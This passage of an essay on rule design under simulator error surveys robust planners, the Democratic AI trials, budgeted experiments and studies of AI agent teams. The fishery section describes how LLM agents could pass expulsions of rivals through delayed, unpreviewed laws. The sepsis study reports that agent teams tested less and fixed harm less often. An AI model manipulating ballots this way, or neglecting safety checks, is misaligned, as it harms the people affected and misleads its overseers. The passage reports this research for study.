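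Zhao and colleagues then used the AI Economist's Gather-Trade-Build economy with four agents. They trained planners with η = 0.23, where η sets how quickly extra coins lose value to an agent, and tested the taxes on new agents that had learned from scratch with other values of η. The ordinary planner beat the Saez formula at 0.23 but not below 0.22 or above 0.28. This range is narrow, since moving from 0.23 to 0.28 makes an extra coin worth about a fifth less to an agent with 100 coins. The ERMAS taxes did better across the whole range tested, raising welfare by up to 15 per cent.

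They also did better at η = 0.23, where the simulator was exactly right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that robustness needn't reduce performance. The result may also mean that the ordinary planner was poorly trained, since no planner could beat one that had found the best tax for η = 0.23 when both were tested there with the same agents. Some of the 15 per cent could then come from better training rather than from preparing for irrational agents.

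The tax experiment in the later version somewhat favored the robust method, because Zhao and colleagues selected its planners using results from a changed economy before the comparison began. They kept nine of up to 15 robust planners based on performance at η = 0.27, and chose ε in a similar way. For every method, they also dropped the six worst test runs because some runs never settled, an awkward step when the purpose is to improve the worst case.

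*Robust Multi-Agent Counterfactual Prediction* describes a related method that leaves the choice of rule to the designer. It calculates bounds on the outcome of a new auction or school-choice system when the assumptions about agents' rationality and payoffs are wrong by a given amount. A designer comparing two rules could increase that amount until their bounds overlap, to find how large the error can be before the ranking of the rules might change.

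### Rules that respond to conditions

A rule can also avoid regret by producing different outcomes in different worlds. The refunded fine does this in the pool game if the agents know m. Brero and colleagues trained a price-dependent display rule with random prices, and it likewise kept serving buyers after costs rose.

A responsive rule is risky when the agents control the information it responds to. In Brero and colleagues' market, suppose sellers' costs are normally 1 but sometimes rise to 1.38, and the platform can raise its price cap from 1.24 to 1.53 when sellers report higher costs.

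| Rule | Consumer surplus, cost 1 | Consumer surplus, cost 1.38 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap always 1.24 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Cap follows honest reports | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Cap follows reports, sellers always report high costs | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Sellers with a cost of 1 earn about twice as much under the higher cap, so they gain by lying. The responsive rule then works exactly like a fixed cap of 1.53. If costs rise less than about 29 per cent of the time, the strict fixed cap gives buyers a higher average surplus, even though it sometimes closes the market.

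The platform could tie the cap to something sellers can't influence, such as a published wholesale price. The refunded fine also avoids the problem, because the planner never needs to learn m.

### Rules that agents can amend

A more open-ended response is to let agents rewrite the rules. In Niranjani and colleagues' pool game, the voters did better than the old constitution when m fell, because they could see its new value. In the September 2026 fishery study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents write their laws as programs, and conditions get worse in some settings.

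Five agents fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. A checker runs each proposed law on a copy of the fishery, the agents see a preview of its effects, and a majority vote puts it into force. Each figure in the table comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the end (35 needed) | Nobody starved, no lawmaking | Nobody starved, with lawmaking |
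| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

After adjustment for the study's six comparisons, the improvement in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The second row describes the case closest to an ordinary simulator error. Fishing limits that suit a full lake become too generous as the lake shrinks, although the early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage if the agents save it. The agents could have rewritten the limits every round. Communities with lawmaking lasted about one round longer than those without it, but were no more likely to avoid starvation.

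In the third row, the lake can't feed five agents for long. The agents often proposed expelling members but rarely agreed to it. Across all three settings, laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 17 per cent of proposals, and only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed.

The form of the ballot made a large difference. In a separate experiment, agents voted on versions of one law taken from an earlier run. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when it would expel an agent immediately and the preview named that agent. It passed 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview showed no effects. Even agents that saw the full program approved the delayed version far more often than the immediate one, and most of them mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. In another test under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 91 per cent of the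 time with a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time with a sentence about self-interest.

An agent that wanted to remove a rival could therefore write a law that takes effect later. Whoever designs the ballot has similar power. None of the agents had instructions to manipulate the vote, so the experiments show that manipulation is possible but don't measure how often agents would try it. A designer who plans to let agents amend the rules would need to simulate the exact ballot as well as the original rules.

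Limits on amendments reduce the danger. The checker already rejected laws that created or destroyed money, and it could have rejected expulsions too. Telling voters that an expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered approval of expelling another agent by 28 percentage points. But in the third setting, only a smaller group could live on the catch alone, so a ban on expulsions would have blocked one of the few laws that could have worked.

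The other solution was to start the community with a reserve of 100 units in a shared treasury, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. With the reserve, nobody starved in 27.5 per cent of runs in the third setting, the same figure as when agents had more time to reason. However, all 11 successful communities in the reasoning group had expelled members, while ten of the 11 with a reserve kept all five. A designer who looked only at the starvation score would rate the two remedies equally. A reserve also helps with many kinds of shortage that nobody predicted, but it requires setting aside resources that may never be needed.

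### Errors outside the set

Each of these methods has limits that someone fixes in advance. The average, worst-case and regret criteria cover only the simulators on the list, an adversary can change only the settings it controls, and amendments can use only the powers that the program gives them. A fine of 1.75 protects the pool game against careless agents, but at m = 0.75 it leaves the group with 45 tokens, the same as a fine of 1. ERMAS varies how the agents behave but not how the pool grows.

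Including more possible simulator errors makes the worst-case and regret criteria more cautious, and with enough imaginable disasters they may favour doing nothing. Manski's approach sets a principled limit by excluding only errors that the evidence contradicts. This still leaves out errors nobody has thought of. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that there may be many equally possible explanations that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

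The refunded fine has no regret at either value of m, so a designer who listed only those two simulators would consider it perfect. The rule that returns each agent's contribution and shares only the growth also has no regret at either value, and unlike the refunded fine, it still works when agents can hide tokens. None of the three criteria can distinguish the two rules unless the list includes a simulator that allows hiding.

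## Testing a selected rule outside the simulator

A trial with real agents can expose an error that nobody listed. If the agents in the pool game can hide tokens, the pool will stay empty under the refunded fine. The designer will see the empty pool in the first round, even if none of the simulators included hiding.

A trial also directly measures the difference between two rules, which past data usually can't do. If all the agents have always kept their tokens, their records fit m = 1.5 and m = 0.75 equally well, because there was never anything in the pool to multiply. But if the designer fines a few randomly chosen groups, those groups end with 90 tokens if m = 1.5 or 45 if m = 0.75, while the rest end with 60. The designer then doesn't have to rely on the worst-case bound of 2e.

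### A redistribution rule put to the vote

Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind have run some of the most complete tests of this kind, using people. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four played a version of the pool game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive an equal amount each, between 2 and 10. The game multiplies the players' contributions by 1.6, and a rule divides the result. The researchers designed three rules by hand: everyone gets an equal share ("strict egalitarian"), each player gets 1.6 times what they put in ("libertarian"), or each player is paid according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed ("liberal egalitarian").

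The researchers found and tested a fourth rule as follows:

1. They trained neural networks to imitate people, using about 4,000 records of earlier games, and checked the predictions on 384 other players.
2. They added a model of voting, in which a simulated player usually votes for the rule that paid it more relative to its coins.
3. They trained a planner to win these votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had come first in a simulated tournament of hand-made rules.
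4. New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted. Each rule's chance of governing the paid bonus rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
| --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
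| Rule trained on rational players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees, trained for about an hour | 62.4% of 244 |

The simulation had correctly identified which hand-designed rule would compete best with the learned one. In the most unequal groups, the learned rule had no reliable advantage over it (47.4 per cent of votes).

The fourth row is the most useful for a rule designer. The rival rule in that row came from the same method, except that its simulated players learned to maximise their own coins instead of imitating people. In unequal groups, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who formed a majority. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left all four worse off. Each rule presumably looked good in its own simulator, so a vote among real people was needed to settle which was better. When all four players received 10 coins, the two rules did about equally well, so the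 assumption that players are rational did harm only in unequal groups.

Koster and colleagues repeated the cycle, using new human games to improve the simulated players. The voters in the final test were new, but the researchers had already tested earlier versions of the rule with real people.

### A pool that can run dry

A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), used a pool that players could exhaust. It started with 200 units. Each round, a rule handed out units to four players, who kept some and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, but the pool could not exceed 200. The planner's welfare function was the total that players kept.

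In the first experiment, 160 groups played 40 rounds each, with 40 groups under each rule. The proportional rule gives players units in proportion to what they returned in the last round, so anyone who returns nothing gets nothing from then on. The mixed rule averages the equal and proportional rules.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds with all four players still receiving units |
| --- | --- |
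| Equal | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% |
| Proportional | 0% |
| Learned | 55% |

Players kept about 150 per cent more under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, the best of the others, and the amounts they kept were more equal. These results closely matched the predictions from simulations. The learned rule cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

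The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour:

player's units = w × pool/4 + (1 − w) × pool × player's share of the last returns

where w = (pool/200)²². With 190 units in the pool, w is 0.32, so the rule divides about a third of them equally. At 150 units w is almost zero and the rule is proportional. In a second experiment, this rule did about as well as the learned one. A retrained planner beat it in a third, with 80 groups per rule, but produced more inequality, and players said they would rather play again under the simple rule. That preference may partly reflect the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but stated only the learned rule's aim.

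In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the retrained planner's rule or the proportional rule. The total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the planner's rule and fell under the proportional rule, so a one-game trial would have underestimated the difference.

In these studies, the simulated players had learned from games played under many random mixtures of equal and proportional division, so their training data included people's reactions to different rules. This probably helped them predict reactions to a new rule. An AI marketplace that has always used one rule has no such variation in its logs, but its operator could create some by varying the rule slightly at random.

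The 40 groups under each rule contained 160 different people. Forty groups of copies of one model would show how much that model's results vary by chance, but not how another model would respond.

### When a trial is worth its cost

*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who runs many units, such as shops, and chooses actions with a simulator fitted to old data. For a rule designer, a unit could be a whole marketplace and an action could be a rule. The paper assumes that units don't affect one another and that the simulator was exactly right for the period of the old data. It also assumes that an unrecorded factor, such as demand, may have changed since then, but only by a limited amount each period.

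A proof shows that, if nothing has changed, no way of collecting more data can beat following the simulator's choice, because a trial adds nothing to what a correct simulator already predicts. But the simulator must also be correct about rules that nobody has tried, which a designer can rarely confirm.

The danger is a change that affects only the rules not in use. Suppose rule A scores 10 points a week more than rule B in the simulator, so the designer adopts A. Each week under A, sellers get more used to competing. This leaves A's score unchanged but adds 1 point to what B would score. After week 10 B would be the better rule, but the records contain only A's constant score, so refitting the simulator to them never reveals this. Over 50 weeks, the best plan is to switch after week 30 and gain 20 points a week for the remaining 20 weeks, or 400 points. In general, when B improves by D points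 a week and overtakes A at week T₀ of T, the loss from never switching is about

D × ((T − T₀)/2)²

Over 100 weeks, the loss is 2,025 points, five times as much for twice the time.

Now suppose the designer runs 100 separate marketplaces under A. In each marketplace, B is either still 10 points a week worse than A or now 5 points a week better, and its score has stopped changing. Trying B in five marketplaces for four weeks loses 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 points if B is worse. If B is better, the trial gains 100 points, and switching all 100 marketplaces to B for another 20 weeks gains 10,000 more. Assuming the trial correctly shows which rule is better, it's worth running if the chance that B is better exceeds about 2 per cent. With only two weeks left after the trial, that chance would have to exceed about 15 per cent.

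Parikh and colleagues write that a trial can add value in two cases, when existing records don't determine the best action or when a change is still under way and refitting may lag behind it. If the records already determine the best action, a trial costs money without adding value.

They also limit the damage, because the operator calculates each trial's loss in the simulator beforehand and runs only trials that fit within a budget. If the simulator is right, the average real loss can't exceed the budget. If it's wrong, the excess is at most proportional to the simulator's error and the number of units tested. If B were really 13 points worse instead of 10, the trial above would lose 260 points, 60 more than planned.

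A trial with a very small budget is almost useless. If running B in one marketplace loses at least 10 points a week when nothing has changed, a budget of 2 points of expected loss allows at most a one-in-five chance of running it for a single week. Even with perfectly precise measurements, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could then detect a real change at most 25 per cent of the time.

The assumption that units don't affect one another fails if a designer gives different rules to sellers in the same marketplace, because each seller's prices affect the others' sales. Assigning rules at random to whole marketplaces avoids this problem, unless the same agents trade in several of them.

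Parikh and colleagues tested their approach on 999 simulated vending machines over 1,024 days, so their "real" system was also a program. When stocking mistakes were expensive and a hidden change affected many machines, budgeted trials earned a median of 72 per cent more than the original policy. Refitting to ordinary sales records earned 51 per cent more, and two methods that kept trying other orders on any machine, without a budget, earned 35 and 50 per cent more. When nothing had changed, the budgeted trials lost about 2 per cent in most cases, while the two unbudgeted methods lost 16 to 30 and 87 to 96 per cent. When mistakes were cheap, no method gained more than 4 per cent.

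Choosing a trial at random worked as well as choosing the one with the highest simulated gain. The simulator was useful for deciding whether to run a trial and estimating its cost.

### Organisational rules for teams of AI agents

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested organisational rules on current AI models, which worked with real tools in artificial settings. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible, so agents had to choose between them.

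With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team across all five models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and rule.

| Change | Increase in cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing harm |
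| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 (may be chance) | 74% |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 | 6% |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Document and lead | 32 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. In ordinary teams, agents ran the complete program less often, and when they noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, they were less likely to fix it. The lead largely restored both habits. The document seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious. Only the combination of the lead and the document worked reliably on every model. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

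A higher score here means that the team's choice between the two goals was closer to the single agent's, which Srinivasan and colleagues treat as the standard. It doesn't mean that the team did better overall, because catching more cases also raises costs.

A second task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap on this task was 3 points, the smallest of the five models. A designer who tested only this task might have decided that a team of Mythos agents didn't need a safety lead.

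*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent per user with a single agent serving everyone, in 77 scenarios with up to five models and usually 20 runs per scenario. The single agent did better in all four settings. When researchers shared a limited budget of computing tokens, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for the shared agent. In a fully booked clinic, separate agents found places for 71 per cent of urgent patients without leaving displaced patients unbooked, compared with 84 per cent for the shared agent.

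Even a simple rule can help in one setting and hurt in another. With Opus 5, letting agents message one another raised the token-budget score from 7 to 30 per cent but lowered the clinic's success rate from 81 to 70 per cent. Appointing a lead also improved the token-budget results. In the clinic, adding three instructions raised the success rate to 95 per cent, above the shared agent's.

The third setting involved group food orders and bookings, in which one user had a special request. The researchers took runs where Opus 5 agents had ignored the request and repeated them with a lead in charge of checkout. The agents then honoured the request in 47 per cent of runs. Repeating the failed runs without a lead produced 46 per cent, so almost all of the apparent improvement was due to chance. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73 per cent.

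Both studies used real agents, but most of their surroundings were artificial. Neither study involved real patients or customers, the sepsis records were synthetic, and language models helped write every scenario in *Worse Together*. The users, their requests and the passage of time were also simulated. These trials can therefore reveal errors in a designer's model of the agents, but not in the designer's assumptions about the payoffs or how real users would respond.

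### A staged test

Tests become more expensive as they get closer to real use, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest. Each stage should test the selected rule, the runner-up and the rule already in force. The run costs below are based on 30 to 55 cents per run, as in the constitution search, and the points come from the marketplace example.

| Stage | Error it can reveal | Approximate cost |
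| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh agents: 30 new runs per rule | Lucky scores, or a rule fitted to the agents used in the search | $30–$50 |
| Unseen models: the same runs on four other models | Dependence on one model | $110–$200 |
| Small live trial: five marketplaces for four weeks | Wrong payoffs, loopholes, users' reactions | 200 points if the rule is 10 points worse |
| Monitoring: five marketplaces stay on the old rule | Later changes in which rule is better | 50 points a week if the new rule is 10 points better |

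More realistic settings take far more computation and time. One pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, with every arrangement of agents, uses about 5.4 billion tokens and takes 370 hours if the runs are done one at a time. Twenty passes would take about ten months, so a designer would have to run many at once or test fewer scenarios. Trials with people can be relatively cheap. At about £15 an hour for 25 minutes each, paying the 640 players in the first common-pool experiment would have cost roughly £4,000.

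The live trial has to score whole groups, because counting individual choices can miss a change in how groups perform. In one test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between two options. Giving each agent its own random number, instead of one number per group, hardly changed how many agents chose the first option (158 of 216, compared with 160). But agents in the same group now chose differently from one another, which let nine of the 24 groups complete all their jobs.

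A small live trial can detect that a rule is disastrous, but not that it is slightly worse than another. If scores vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula for choosing between two rules gives about 135 groups per rule to detect a difference of 0.02. The trial also has to last long enough for owners to think reprogramming their agents is worthwhile. Otherwise, it measures only how agents behave before they adapt.

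Monitoring requires keeping some groups under the old rule, because another rule may overtake the new one even while the new rule's score hardly changes, as happened with the evolved constitution in the pool game.

The designer should set the condition for withdrawing the rule before launch, when there is less temptation to explain away bad results. The condition could be that the new rule scores clearly below the old one in a weekly comparison, or that any group suffers a specified harm. If each weekly comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 64 per cent. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.25 per cent keeps the total below 5 per cent, but real problems then take longer to detect. A separate limit on serious harm can trigger withdrawal at once.

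Withdrawing a rule may not restore the old results, because agents and their owners have adapted to the new one. The designer can check this during the live trial by returning one or two marketplaces to the old rule early and seeing whether their scores return to their earlier levels.
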